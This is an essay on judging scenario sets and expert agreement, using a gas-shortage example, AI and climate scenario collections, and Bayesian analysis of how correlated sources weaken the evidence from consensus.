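Suppose the minister has a well-defined element, E, that the design did not put there. She also has n scenarios, S₁ to Sₙ, no two of which can happen together, with probabilities p₁ to pₙ. The uncovered probability, r, is what remains:

r = 1 − (p₁ + … + pₙ)

Every future with a shortage belongs either to exactly one of the scenarios or to none of them. The probability that a particular scenario happens and brings a shortage is the probability of the scenario times the probability of a shortage given that scenario. Adding up all the cases gives

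P(E) = p₁P(E | S₁) + … + pₙP(E | Sₙ) + r P(E | none of them)

The scenarios contain no information about the last conditional probability, which could be anything from 0 to 1. P(E) therefore lies between the sum of the other terms and that sum plus r. The width of this range is r, however many scenarios there are.

| Scenario set | Uncovered probability | Chance of a shortage within each scenario | Range for P(E) |
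|---|---|---|---|
| Five detailed stories at 1% each | 95% | 100% | 5% to 100% |
| Five less detailed stories at 8% each | 60% | 100% | 40% to 100% |
| Five broad classes, 90% in total | 10% | 70% | 63% to 73% |

The broad classes are the most informative of the three sets, although a shortage isn't certain in any class. In the other two sets, a shortage occurs in every scenario, but the minister still can't tell from them whether a shortage is more likely than not.

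She can narrow the range by estimating the probability of a shortage in the futures that nobody wrote down. If she puts it at 20% and gives each of the five stories a probability of 8%, the overall probability of a shortage is 40% + 0.6 × 20% = 52%. If she gives each story 1%, the total is 5% + 0.95 × 20% = 24%, with only 5 percentage points coming from the scenarios and 19 from her own judgment about unwritten futures.

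Adding more scenarios that contain a shortage can raise the bottom of the probability range but can't lower the top. A sixth scenario with an 8% chance and a shortage would raise the bottom from 40% to 48% and leave the top at 100%, while one with the same chance and no shortage would lower the top to 92%. If every scenario in a set is certain to contain the element, the set can't rule out that the element is certain to happen, so a team that wants to test the shortage should look for believable futures without one.

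The formula also requires the scenarios to be mutually exclusive, and many aren't. GO-Science states that its scenarios are not, and that the real future could combine them or move from one to another. If a trade conflict and a weak economy each have a 30% chance, with a 10% chance that both happen, together they cover 50% of the probability, not 60%. The minister can avoid counting the overlap twice by assigning each future to a single class. For instance, she might put every future with a trade conflict in the trade-conflict class, whatever the economy does.

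### Precise stories and broad classes

The narrow range in the last row of the table requires someone to judge how often a shortage would occur across all the ways in which, say, renewables could grow quickly. The minister can't read the figure of 70% off the scenarios, because a broad class, unlike a precise story, leaves open whether a shortage happens.

If the minister can only place that figure between 50% and 90%, her range for P(E) becomes 45% to 91%. Broadening the scenarios has moved much of the uncertainty from the uncovered futures into the classes. This is still progress, because an energy economist can study how often gas would run short if renewables grew quickly, but has no basis for estimating how often it would run short in futures we haven't thought of.

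A reader can easily assign a probability to a class of scenarios and then, without noticing, treat one story from that class as certain. The heading "Trade conflict" may have a 20% chance, while the story under it, with its cut in deliveries and its rationing in 2032, has perhaps a 1% chance. If the minister gives each of her five headings 20% and treats the shortage in each story as certain under that heading, she gets a total of 100% and wrongly concludes from only five short stories that a shortage is inevitable.

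*AI Scenarios 2030* contains both levels. It sorts its five scenarios into three trajectories, in which the advance of AI capabilities has slowed, continued or taken off by 2030. These classes cover nearly every course that progress could take. But the third contains only one scenario, Take-Off, in which misaligned systems (AI systems that do not act as people intended) pose severe risks. None of the five scenarios describes a rapid acceleration in which developers keep their systems under control, though it would belong to the same trajectory. Readers therefore can't use the set to judge how often a take-off would bring such risks.

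The 2023 selection process also shows some of what that set leaves out. Of the 13 combinations left after the first round, eight lost the vote. The team had not rejected those eight as implausible or incoherent, so their probability belongs in r, along with that of futures shaped by something other than the five uncertainties. Few teams publish their discarded combinations, but when they are available, they are a good place to look for futures without the recurring element.

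### Why the share of scenarios is not a probability

The formula doesn't use the number of scenarios that contain an element. If k out of n scenarios contain it, the formula gives a probability of k/n when the scenarios cover every possibility, all are equally likely, and the element is either certain or impossible in each one. Scenario teams rarely aim for any of these conditions. The experts who voted on the AI scenarios chose them for being diverse and informative. Three of the five scenarios score 4 or 5 out of 5 for capability, but this doesn't mean highly capable AI had a 60% chance.

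The mistake is more tempting when the collection is large. The database behind the IPCC's Sixth Assessment Report contains 3,131 scenarios. The IPCC could sort 1,202 of them by temperature after checking their quality and fit with historical trends. Of these, 541 (45%) have a better than 67% chance of limiting warming to 2°C. Only 29 (about 2%) have at least an even chance of exceeding 4°C.

The IPCC warns that the number of scenarios in a category gives some insight into the literature but does not indicate that the category is more probable. So the 45% of scenarios that follow a 2°C path do not imply a 45% chance that the world will get onto one. Modellers often start from a climate target and work out how the world could meet it, which is why hundreds of scenarios reach the target.

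The IPCC calls the database an "ensemble of opportunity" because it consists of whatever scenarios teams chose to submit. This can have a large effect on the statistics. Ida Sognnæs and Glen Peters measured the effect in *Influence of individual models and studies on quantitative mitigation findings* (2025) by removing models and studies from the database and recalculating the results. Four models produced two thirds of the scenarios, according to *Uneven representation of scenarios in IPCC report can lead to biased recommendations*, a summary by their research centre, CICERO.

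In scenarios that limit warming to 1.5°C, the median cut in greenhouse-gas emissions between 2019 and 2030 is 43%. It is 50% without REMIND, the model that contributed the most scenarios. REMIND accounts for 42% of the 1.5°C scenarios and at first reduces emissions more slowly than the other models. The median year for reaching net-zero greenhouse-gas emissions, when removals balance the remaining emissions, is 2098. It is 2084 without the study that contributed the most scenarios. That study's design keeps many of its scenarios from reaching net zero before 2100, which shifted this headline result.

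Analysts can correct for some of this. For an earlier report on 1.5°C of warming, the IPCC left 13 scenarios from one modelling group out of its emissions statistics because they were almost identical. Beath, Smith and colleagues, in *A weighting framework to improve the use of emissions scenario ensembles*, replace such case-by-case decisions with a formula. Each scenario i gets the weight

w(i) = R(i) × Q(i) / D(i)

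where R measures its relevance to the question, Q measures its quality, and D is larger the more it resembles other scenarios in the collection. Adjusting for similarity in this way moves the median net-zero year in the 1.5°C scenarios from 2098 to 2088.

The weights keep near-copies from counting many times, so the statistics summarize the literature more fairly. A weighted share of scenarios still isn't a probability, because a relevant, well-made and unusual scenario can be very unlikely to happen. Weighting also can't account for a future that no submitted scenario describes, because it only changes how much each scenario in the collection counts.

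Nappo, in *Design principles for the IPCC emission scenario ensemble*, argues that the database has this problem, which he calls "missing variety". Its scenarios represent too little of the relevant uncertainty, partly because the IPCC collects them without a predetermined design. The models also tend to treat social and technological change as gradual, so they represent political upheavals and sudden changes in behaviour poorly. Most scenarios assume moderate growth in population and income, and very few explore the extremes of population. If a thousand more teams submitted scenarios with the same gradual changes and moderate growth, the uncovered probability would hardly fall.

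## Finding out whether the scenarios were produced independently

Scenarios that add little coverage might still be useful as evidence. If five organisations each publish a scenario with a gas shortage, the minister can count them as five separate judgments only to the extent that the teams worked independently.

### Auditing the five gas scenarios

She can start by listing each scenario's authors, advisers, funders, sources, models, data and date, then mark everything that two or more scenarios share. For each recurring element, she then asks whether one of these overlaps could explain why it recurs. Suppose part of her list looks like this.

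| Publisher | Year | Forecast of gas imports | Outsiders who read the draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid operator | 2023 | Its own | None |
| Energy ministry | 2024 | The grid operator's | University, oil company |
| University | 2024 | The grid operator's | Energy ministry |
| Environmental group | 2025 | The university's, which comes from the grid operator | University |
| Oil company | 2025 | Its own | None |

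Only two of the five teams made their own forecast of gas imports. The ministry, the university and the environmental group all used the grid operator's forecast, although the environmental group cites only the university. If the operator was too pessimistic, four of the five scenarios contain the same mistake. The minister therefore has at most two independent forecasts of whether imports will fall short.

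The second scenario, from the oil company, may not be independent either. The company's analysts read the ministry's draft a year before they published, so they may have got the idea of a shortage there and then looked for figures to support it. Dates help show who could have influenced whom. The grid operator published first, so it is unlikely to have taken the idea of a shortage from the others.

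Scenarios can be independent on one element and not on another. In all five, new reactors might also open late. If the ministry learned this from its inspectors and the university from construction records abroad, their shared gas forecast doesn't make their agreement about reactors less independent. But a shared funder could affect many elements at once. For example, a company that builds gas terminals might prefer to pay for studies that find a need for them.

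An overlap shows only that an element could have passed from one team to another. Dated drafts are better evidence because they show whether the element was there before the teams talked. The audit can also miss connections, since analysts who never met may have taken the same university course or read the same newspaper articles without listing them as sources.

### Scenario teams that advise each other

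*The future of AI*, by the European think tank Centre for Future Generations, is a useful real example because the think tank has published a detailed account of how it worked. The set has five scenarios, each with two endings. The scenarios differ mainly in whether AI that automates research leads to fast progress and whether one developer leads or several competing ones do.

The Centre for Future Generations developed the scenarios between August 2024 and April 2025. During that work it exchanged views with the AI 2027 team and with Convergence Analysis, which published Katzke's essay. It also joined the AI Scenarios Network, a study group founded by Convergence Analysis, in which researchers from several organisations met regularly and criticised each other's scenarios. The Centre's panel of 20 outside experts included Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, who co-wrote AI 2027, and Tom Davidson,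 who built a well-known model of how fast AI could improve once it helps with AI research.

The projects also share numbers. The Centre's team usually took AI 2027's projections as an upper limit on the computing power used in each year's largest training run. Its starting growth rates, between 2.5 and 3.5 times a year, are close to AI 2027's figure of 3.4.

This contact improved the scenarios by adding a future that the set would otherwise have left out. The team had first assumed that an arms race between the United States and China would lead to acute conflict. Experts suggested that the two countries might instead settle into a long rivalry without open war, and the team wrote a separate ending for each possibility.

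But the same contact makes agreement between the projects weaker evidence. Suppose five teams work alone, and each has a 20% chance of making a particular mistake. If their mistakes are unrelated, all five will make it only 0.03% of the time (0.2⁵). Now suppose the teams meet, and their discussion halves the chance of the mistake to 10% but leaves them all with the same opinion. Each scenario is more reliable than before, but all five are now wrong together 10% of the time. Meeting therefore helps a reader who wants one good scenario, but it makes the teams' agreement less informative.

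Both projects include AI that speeds up its own development by automating AI research. It drives the story of AI 2027, and the Centre lists it first among its takeaways. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Davidson could all have passed it on, though probably not through their comments on the draft, since automated research was one of the nine parameters from which the team built its scenarios. But the idea is much older than either project. The mathematician I. J. Good described a feedback loop of this kind in the 1960s, and people who write about advanced AI generally know the argument. The two teams' agreement therefore adds little support beyond the argument itself, which readers can judge directly.

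Despite their contact, the projects disagree on some points. In the Centre's Plateau scenario, developers run out of good training data and larger models bring sharply diminishing returns. In one of its endings, AI has become an ordinary tool by 2029. The overlap with AI 2027 is no reason to discount this scenario, because it is hard to see how the Centre's team could have taken it from there.

One team wrote all ten of the Centre's own endings, so agreement among them is not independent. When several scenarios began in a similar way, the team used the same text until an event separated them, so an early event may appear in several scenarios because they share that text. The team also left out futures in which powerful open-weight models, which anyone can download, circulate without large-scale misuse. It did so because misuse matters more to policymakers, not because it thought those futures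 unlikely.

The Centre chose not to assign likelihoods to its scenarios, yet one of its takeaways, that "non-disruptive AI scenarios are unlikely", is a forecast. Its reason is that even widespread use of existing AI could change work and culture. That may be right, but the ten endings are not ten separate judgments supporting the forecast.

### Surveys, forecasting platforms and models of computing power

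Forecasts of artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most economically valuable work at least as well as people, raise the same problem. In the RAND report *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) find that expert surveys, prediction markets and models based on computing power have all moved towards earlier dates. They think the consistency of this shift "across independent methods strengthens the signal", although all the methods have significant limitations.

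| Method | Earlier median | Later median |
|---|---|---|
| Surveys of AI researchers | 2060 (asked in 2022) | 2047 (asked in 2023) |
| Forecasters on Metaculus | About 2070 (in 2020) | About 2033 (in early 2026) |
| Ajeya Cotra's model of computing power | About 2050 (in 2020) | About 2040 (in 2022) |

The rows show the same direction but different dates, partly because they use different definitions. The researchers estimated when machines would outperform humans at every task, while Metaculus has to use criteria that someone can check, which are easier to meet.

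The methods do differ. A survey asks many researchers their opinions. Metaculus combines the forecasts of people who compete to be accurate. Cotra estimated how much computing power it would take to train a human-level system, using comparisons with the brain and with evolution, and then projected when developers could afford it. These differences protect against errors specific to one method. The wording of a question can shift survey answers by many years, but it can't affect Cotra's calculation, so badly worded questions probably don't explain the whole shift towards earlier dates.

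Differences between the three methods don't protect against an error shared by the people using them. Researchers, Metaculus forecasters and modellers saw the same new AI systems released and read about the same trends in computing power. If they all overestimated what those systems implied for general intelligence, all three dates would be too early, even if they agreed with each other.

People who use one method can also read the results of another. The Centre for Future Generations openly used the median Metaculus forecast in its fastest scenario to estimate how well AI would do on a test of research tasks by the end of 2025. That forecast was 1.21, on a scale where 1 is the performance of a strong reference solution. Agreement between the scenario and Metaculus on this number is therefore not independent evidence. Metaculus forecasters can also read Cotra's report before they enter a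 date, and researchers can look at Metaculus before they answer a survey.

Sarma and colleagues recognise much of this. They warn that forecasting communities and AI companies share social networks and incentives, which can lead to correlated errors. They also decline to treat companies' spending on AI as independent confirmation of short timelines, because the biggest investors often make the boldest claims about when AGI will arrive. But they call surveys, markets and models independent without applying the same caution. They rate the shift in timelines as a highly robust signal, and say that their ratings concern consistency and independence.

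Sarma and colleagues also cite an "independent European policy assessment" that put AGI plausibly between 2030 and 2040 or earlier. RAND also published that assessment, which by their own account reviewed the same evidence. Bengüsu Özcan, who co-wrote it, is the contact for the Centre for Future Generations' scenarios, whose expert panel included Jeff Alstott of RAND. Sarma and colleagues also thank Cotra and Kokotajlo, whose forecasts they discuss, for their comments. None of this is improper, and consulting the people under review probably reduces mistakes about their work. But what may look like many separate opinions come from a fairly small group of people.

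A better check would use different inputs. Davidson's "semi-informative priors" start from how long people have tried to build AGI without success. They build on Laplace's rule that an event that has not happened in n attempts has a probability of 1/(n + 2) of happening on the next one. After 70 years of failure, counting each year as one attempt, that is about 1.4%. Davidson adjusts the rule, for example by counting growth in research effort as additional attempts. His central dates for AGI range from the 2030s to the middle of the century, and are generally later than those of models built from technical details.

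Davidson also built the model of AI progress mentioned above, but it uses different inputs from his other method. The model uses assumptions about how AI speeds up research, while the other method uses a record of past failures. An audit that only compared names would miss this difference and mark the two as dependent. Agreement between them on a date would be informative, although one person chose the assumptions in both.

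### Family resemblance among climate models

Climate scientists have been treating agreement as evidence for longer. Pirtle, Meyer and Hamilton (2010), in *What does it mean when climate models agree?*, searched six leading climate journals from 1990 onwards and found 118 articles that used agreement between models to support confidence in their results. They found very little work on whether the models were independent.

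The reasoning behind such articles goes back to the biologist Richard Levins. Every model simplifies, so every model is false in some respect. If several models with different simplifications give the same result, the result probably doesn't depend on any one of them. Levins wrote that "our truth is the intersection of independent lies". But the reasoning fails if the models share a defect, as they may have for the Atlantic circulation.

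Climate models often share features for historical reasons. By the 1960s, four groups were trying to build realistic models of the global atmosphere. Former students or junior researchers from these groups founded some of the later groups. Few people built a model from scratch because it was expensive, and many later groups began with a version of an existing one. The groups continued to share ideas, data, staff and computer code.

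Pirtle and colleagues looked at the 23 models in the IPCC's 2007 report. Two were an older and a newer model from Britain's Hadley Centre, with some of the same main developers. Other pairs differed only in spatial resolution. It is therefore a mistake to count the 23 models as 23 independent sources of evidence. In one study from that period, 18 of 19 models projected that the American Southwest would become drier, but nobody can tell how strongly that agreement supports the projection without knowing how the models are related.

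Choosing models for their past accuracy can make the problem worse. In a study of the South Asian monsoon, researchers started with 22 models and kept the six that best reproduced past rainfall. All six projected more monsoon rain. Their record is a reason to trust them, but they may have performed well because they treat some process in the same way, and that shared treatment may also explain why their projections agree. A minister who keeps only the gas scenarios that most accurately described the last ten years faces the same difficulty.

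Researchers can try to measure dependence from models' output. Abramowitz and Gupta, whose work Pirtle and colleagues discuss, measured the distance between models by how differently they behaved under the same conditions. Knutti, Masson and Gettelman (2013), in *Climate model genealogy*, used similarities in simulated climate to draw family trees, in which related models tend to appear close together. Pennell and Reichler (2011), in *On the Effective Number of Climate Models*, estimated how many independent models would contain as much information as the 24 they examined. The number was much smaller than 24, and the inclusion of models from the same centre explained only part of the difference.

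Pirtle and colleagues point out that a measure based on results will treat two models as related if both reproduce the climate accurately, since their results will be similar even if their builders never met and made different assumptions about causes. The similarity term in Beath and colleagues' weights for emissions scenarios has the same limitation. Pirtle and colleagues therefore want scientists to compare the causal assumptions inside the models as well, but offer no formula for doing so.

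Shared mistakes are better evidence than shared results that two scenarios were not produced independently. A teacher who suspects copying looks at the wrong answers, since two good pupils will both have the right ones. If the university and the environmental group give the same wrong capacity for a gas terminal, almost certainly one copied the other or both used the same faulty source. The minister can find such errors without knowing what will happen by 2040.

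### Scenarios written by language models

Organisations now use language models to draft reports about the future, which is another possible source of overlap between scenarios. If a team asks one model for 100 scenarios, all 100 come from the same source. Using several models may add less independence than it seems to, because developers train them on much of the same text and in similar ways.

Two studies from 2025 support this concern. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang and colleagues) found that different models often gave strikingly similar answers to open-ended requests. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues) found that when two models both got a question wrong, they often chose the same wrong answer. The more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different companies. Better models may therefore write better scenarios while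 their agreement becomes less informative, much as with the teams that met.

Sarma and colleagues had models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic write most of the text of the RAND report. The researchers supplied the outlines, checked facts and citations, and revised the drafts. They found invented citations and claims stated with more confidence than the sources justified. They saw no sign that these errors pushed the analysis in one direction, but remained alert to the possibility that the models had the same blind spots. If other organisations draft their reports with the same models, an audit should record that as it would a shared adviser.

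Neither of the 2025 studies was about scenario planning, but *Anticipating Impacts* (Kieslich, Diakopoulos and Helberger, 2023) provides some informal evidence on it. The researchers asked people to write short scenarios about AI and the news, and wanted to exclude any that a language model had written. When they gave ChatGPT the study's instructions, it often produced stories with a very similar structure. They stopped participants from pasting text into the form, and flagged scenarios for four reasons: a detection program rated the text as probably machine-written, the writer spent under 20 minutes on the story, the writer spent under two minutes on the instructions, or the text resembled ChatGPT's usual output. They removed 17 scenarios with at least two flags.

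No single flag is reliable, and fast human writers may have produced some of the 17. A direct test would be to give the same brief to separate groups of people and to several models, then count how often two scenarios share an element that the brief didn't mention. If pairs of models share far more such elements than pairs of people do, readers should give agreement among the models much less weight.

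### Writing before discussing

Teams can work independently and still benefit from each other's criticism if each team first writes and dates a draft alone. The teams then meet, criticise each other's drafts and revise them. Readers can count how many first drafts contain an element to see whether several teams thought of it separately, and use the revised drafts for the best account of how it could happen. This works only if the teams keep and publish their first drafts.

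The Centre for Future Generations showed its experts a draft and asked them whether it was plausible and what was missing. This is a good way to find mistakes, but someone who has just read a set of AI scenarios may find it hard to think of a very different one. If the Centre had first asked each expert to list the most important events they expected, it could have compared lists that the draft had not influenced.

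Kieslich and colleagues kept their participants much more separate. In August and September 2023, they recruited 156 residents of European Union countries through an online platform: 52 news consumers, 52 content creators such as journalists and copywriters, and 52 people who worked in information technology. Each participant wrote a story of about 300 words in an online form, with no group discussion. The researchers excluded 20 off-topic stories and the 17 with two or more flags, leaving 119. Two of the researchers separately coded 30 of these for the harms described, then agreed on a common scheme, which one of them applied to the rest.

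| Harm described | News consumers | Content creators | Technology developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job losses | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Errors in the news | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Difficulty telling fact from fiction | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Loss of revenue | Yes | Yes | No |
| Harm to mental health | Yes | No | No |

The differences between the groups suggest that a writer's background affects which harms come to mind. The agreement between them is harder to interpret. The instructions asked everyone to describe risks or negative impacts five years ahead, so every story was bound to include some harm. Before writing, participants also read a description of generative AI that covered its problems with accuracy, attribution and bias. When all three groups wrote about errors in the news, they may have been repeating what they had just read. The description didn't list job losses, so it is a less likely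 explanation for why they came up, though by 2023 everyone could have read about AI and jobs elsewhere.

A "yes" in the table is also easy to get, because it takes only one person in the group to mention the harm. If each writer had a 5% chance of mentioning a harm, there would be a 65% chance that at least one of the 35 consumers, one of the 41 creators and one of the 43 developers mentioned it. The number of separate writers who raised each harm would be more informative.

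Working alone therefore kept the participants from influencing each other, but the briefing could still influence them all. Researchers could separate the two effects by giving the description of AI to only half of the writers in each group. Similarly, the minister could give one new team the grid operator's forecast and another only the records of terminals, contracts and past demand. She could then ask both to describe the country's electricity supply in 2040, without mentioning a shortage herself. If the second team's scenario also includes a gas shortage, the operator's forecast can't be the reason.

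## Calculating how much agreement raises confidence

Once the minister knows how far the five teams relied on each other, she can estimate how much their agreement should raise her confidence that a gas shortage is coming. One way is to ask how much more likely each scenario would be to include a shortage if one were coming than if one were not.

### Bayes' rule with odds

Bayes' rule describes how evidence should change a probability. It is simplest with odds, which divide the probability that a claim is true by the probability that it is false. If the minister gives a shortage a 20% chance before she reads the scenarios, her odds are 0.2/0.8 = 0.25. She updates them by multiplying:

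odds after the evidence = odds before × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio of one scenario is the chance that its writers include a shortage if one is coming, divided by the chance that they include one if none is coming. If these chances are 0.6 and 0.4, the ratio is 1.5, so one scenario raises her odds from 0.25 to 0.375, a probability of 27% (0.375/1.375).

If five teams worked independently, she multiplies the odds by 1.5 five times. The joint ratio is 7.6, which raises the odds to 1.9 and the probability to about 65%. If the five scenarios are copies of one source, they count as one piece of evidence, and the probability stays at 27%. Her audit found at most two independent forecasts of gas imports, and counting both gives 36%.

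Teams are independent if, once we know whether a shortage is coming, learning that one team included it doesn't help us predict whether another did. Independent teams that forecast well will still tend to agree, because they are all describing the same future.

The result also depends heavily on her starting probability. Five independent scenarios would raise a probability of 2% to only 13%, but 50% to 88%. She also must not count the same information twice. If she got her initial 20% from the grid operator's forecast, a scenario based on that forecast gives her no reason to change that estimate.

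She should also count the scenarios that leave the shortage out. With the same chances, each of those has a ratio of 0.4/0.6, or about 0.67, which exactly cancels one scenario that includes the shortage. Three scenarios with a shortage and two without therefore raise her confidence only as much as a single scenario with a shortage would.

### Why writers include the shortage

A shortage in 2040 can't cause anyone to write about it in 2024. Scenarios that describe one are evidence for it only if something that already exists makes both the shortage and the writing more likely. A failing gas field could do this, since it brings a shortage closer and worries the analysts who study it. If the writers never looked at the field or anything else connected with future supply, their scenarios are no evidence about whether one will happen.

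The writers may have included the shortage only because it makes a good story. If 90% of writers would include one whether or not it was coming, the likelihood ratio is 0.9/0.9 = 1, and any number of such scenarios would leave the probability of a shortage at 20%.

When nearly every writer includes a dramatic event, a scenario that omits it can be more informative than one that includes it. Suppose writers include a shortage 95% of the time if one is coming and 90% of the time if not. Five independent scenarios with a shortage raise its probability from 20% to only 25%. A single scenario without one has a likelihood ratio of 0.05/0.10, which halves the odds and lowers the probability from 20% to 11%.

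The ratio can even fall below 1. Some teams aim to describe what their readers haven't thought of. If clear signs of a coming shortage lead everyone to expect it, such a team may leave it out. Its scenarios would then include a shortage more often when none was coming than when one was.

Nobody has measured these chances for scenario writers, and small differences in them greatly change the result when the minister multiplies the ratios. Five independent scenarios raise a confidence of 20% to 38% if each has a ratio of 1.2, and to 89% if each has a ratio of 2. The calculation is most useful for finding out which assumptions would justify high confidence.

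### When all the teams may have copied

The minister usually won't know whether the teams copied. Suppose she thinks there is a 50% chance that they all followed one source and a 50% chance that they worked independently. For n scenarios that all include a shortage, the joint likelihood ratio is

(0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.6ⁿ) / (0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.4ⁿ)

In both the numerator and the denominator, the first term covers the case where teams copied a source, so only the source had to include the shortage. The second covers the case where the teams worked independently, so every team had to include it.

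| Scenarios, all with a shortage | Joint ratio | Probability of a shortage | Probability that the teams copied |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.50 | 27% | 50% |
| 3 | 1.76 | 31% | 82% |
| 5 | 1.65 | 29% | 95% |
| 10 | 1.51 | 27% | 99.7% |

Her confidence in the shortage peaks when three scenarios agree and declines as more do. Five independent teams would all include a shortage 8% of the time if it were coming and 1% of the time if it weren't. Five teams that copied the same source would all include it 60% of the time if it were coming and 40% of the time if it weren't. As more scenarios agree, it becomes more likely that the teams copied, and copied scenarios together provide only as much evidence as their source.

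In this model, four out of five scenarios including a shortage is much better evidence than all five including one. If one scenario did not include a shortage, the five could not all have copied the same source, so the minister could treat them as independent. The one without a shortage would cancel one of the four with it, and the remaining three give a joint ratio of 3.4 and a probability of 46%.

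Copying is usually partial. A team may take the import forecast from someone else and do its own work on demand. One team's dissent also does not prove that the other four worked independently. The minister should replace the 50% with whatever figure her audit supports. But when many scenarios agree, even a small chance that they were all copied matters. Ten independent scenarios would have a joint ratio of 58, and a 1% chance that all ten were copies reduces it to 2.9.

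### Hidden faults that produce agreement

Witnesses who have never met can also agree because the questioning was flawed. *Too good to be true* (Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues, 2016) calculates how confidence changes when such a flaw is rare but possible.

The simplest case is an imaginary Roman pot, dug up in Britain, that could have been made in either Britain or Italy. A laboratory tests it for a trace element found in British clay, and the test is wrong 30% of the time. But 1% of pots come from makers who added the element, and those pots test positive 90% of the time wherever they were made. If every test is positive, the probability that the pot is British rises from 50% to about 95% after five tests, then falls to about 62% after twenty. An ordinary British pot would almost certainly have tested negative at least once in twenty tests, so twenty positive results suggest that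 the maker added the element, in which case the test can't show where the pot was made.

Gunn and colleagues apply the same model to police identity parades, in which a witness tries to pick the culprit out of a line. In one set of experiments, witnesses identified the culprit 52% of the time. When he was absent, 80% still chose somebody, which gives an innocent suspect in a line of six about a 13% chance of being chosen. Gunn and colleagues then suppose that 1% of parades are biased, perhaps because the suspect stands out, and that witnesses at a biased parade choose him 90% of the time, whether or not he is guilty.

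If a suspect initially has a 50% chance of being guilty, three unanimous witnesses raise it to about 94%. Further unanimous witnesses lower the probability, which is about 52% with thirteen and never reaches 95% with any number. Even if only one identity parade in 10,000 is biased, ten unanimous witnesses are less convincing than three.

Gunn and colleagues see an early grasp of this problem in ancient Jewish law. In capital cases the Sanhedrin, a court of 23 judges, acquitted any defendant whom all the judges found guilty. The reason given in the Talmud passage they quote is that a court had to delay its sentence until the next day in the hope of finding new points for the defence. That reason isn't quite about biased proceedings, so the statistical reasoning may belong to Gunn and colleagues rather than the court. They also accept that judges talk to one another, which their model ignores.

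Bias can weaken the evidence from agreement more than copying does. If all five gas teams copied one source, the minister still has that source's judgment, so the joint ratio never falls below 1.5. A biased parade provides no evidence of guilt, and the ratio falls back towards 1 as unanimous witnesses accumulate.

For scenarios, the hidden fault could be a fashion. Suppose there is a 5% chance that gas shortages are so fashionable that each team has a 95% chance of including one, whatever the state of the gas market. Otherwise the teams work independently, with the usual chances of 0.6 and 0.4. Five scenarios with a shortage then raise the probability from 20% to 37%, and ten raise it from 20% to only 23%. If there were no chance of a fashion, five would raise it to 65% and ten to 94%.

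This assumes that the fashion is unrelated to the real gas market. Gunn and colleagues point out that if 80% of the contaminated pots were British, a long run of positive tests would move the probability towards 80% rather than 50%. Likewise, if analysts usually start writing about shortages when gas stocks are low, the fashion is some evidence of a shortage, and the minister should ask what started it.

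Another of their examples shows that repeating a test can't reduce the chance of error below the chance that the test itself is broken. Cryptographers use a test for prime numbers that wrongly accepts a non-prime at most a quarter of the time, so after 64 repetitions the chance of a wrong answer should be at most 1 in 2¹²⁸. But a memory fault could make the program accept every number. Gunn and colleagues put the chance of that at about 1 in 4 trillion after a month in ordinary memory, which is over 2⁸⁰ times larger than the risk the cryptographers calculated. Similarly, if every gas scenario relies on the same import forecast, and that forecast has a 10% chance of being badly wrong, writing more scenarios from it doesn't reduce that chance.

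### Separating the strength of each scenario from their similarity

Copying and fashion both change how likely the scenarios are to agree. Dethier, in *Contrast Classes and Agreement in Climate Modeling*, uses a formula from the philosopher Wayne Myrvold that separates this effect from the strength of the individual pieces of evidence. Let H be the claim that a shortage is coming, and let e₁ to eₙ be the facts that each of n scenarios includes one. The joint likelihood ratio is

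P(e₁, …, eₙ | H) / P(e₁, …, eₙ | not H) = [S(H) / S(not H)] × r₁ × … × rₙ

Here r₁ is the likelihood ratio of the first scenario alone, P(e₁ | H) / P(e₁ | not H), and the other r terms are the same for the other scenarios. S(H) measures how much more often the scenarios agree than independent ones would, if a shortage is coming:

S(H) = P(e₁, …, eₙ | H) / [P(e₁ | H) × … × P(eₙ | H)]

S(not H) measures the same thing if no shortage is coming. If the scenarios are independent, S(H) and S(not H) both equal 1, so the joint ratio is the product of the individual ratios.

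If a shortage is coming, five independent teams would all include it 7.8% of the time. The example's 50% chance of copying raises this to 33.9%, so S(H) is 4.4. If no shortage is coming, copying raises the chance that all five include one from 1.0% to 20.5%, so S(not H) is 20. Dividing S(H) by S(not H) gives 0.22, and multiplying that by 7.6, the product of the five single ratios, gives the 1.65 in the table.

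The formula shows why the teams don't have to be strictly independent. If discussion among them makes unanimity three times as likely whether or not a shortage is coming, both S terms equal 3 and cancel, so the joint ratio is still 7.6. Dependence weakens the evidence only when it multiplies the probability of agreement by more if the claim is false than if it is true.

Copying multiplies the chance of a shared mistake by more than it multiplies the chance of a shared success, because independent teams seldom all make the same mistake. The minister therefore can't dismiss the overlaps in her audit just because the formula allows for harmless ones. She needs to ask whether each overlap would have produced the same agreement if no shortage were coming.

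### Parker's objections to agreement among climate models

Philosophers disagree about what these calculations imply for climate science. Parker's *When Climate Models Agree* (2011) asks what scientists may conclude when all of today's models support the same claim about the future climate. She focuses on claims that scientists don't already consider very likely or very unlikely. This excludes continued global warming, which basic physics, observations and simpler models also support.

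Agreement among models might show that a claim is likely to be true. It would if the group nearly always included at least one model that gave the right answer, because when all the models agree, that one must agree too. This resembles the argument from coverage, with models in place of futures. Scientists could try to build such a group by sampling the whole range of plausible models, but modelling centres don't coordinate their work to do this, and nobody knows where the range ends. Scientists could also rely on the group's past success, but they can't yet check its predictions for the late 21st century against events.

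Agreement might instead justify a significant increase in confidence without making the claim likely. This requires the models to be more likely to agree on the claim if it is true than if it is false, and it isn't enough for each model to be more reliable than chance. Suppose two gas teams each have the usual 0.6 chance of including a shortage if one is coming and 0.4 if not. If a shortage is coming, the teams have plenty of data and work independently, so both include it 36% of the time (0.6²). If none is coming, nobody collects new data and both teams repeat the same old outlook, so both include it 40% of the time. A shortage in either scenario alone is evidence that one is coming, but a shortage in both is slight evidence against it, because the likelihood ratio is 0.36/0.40 = 0.9.

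Parker also considers Condorcet's jury theorem, an 18th-century result about voting. If five jurors vote independently and each is right 60% of the time, the majority is right 68% of the time, and larger juries do better. To use the theorem, scientists would need to show that models tend to be right about long-term climate and that their errors are not too closely related.

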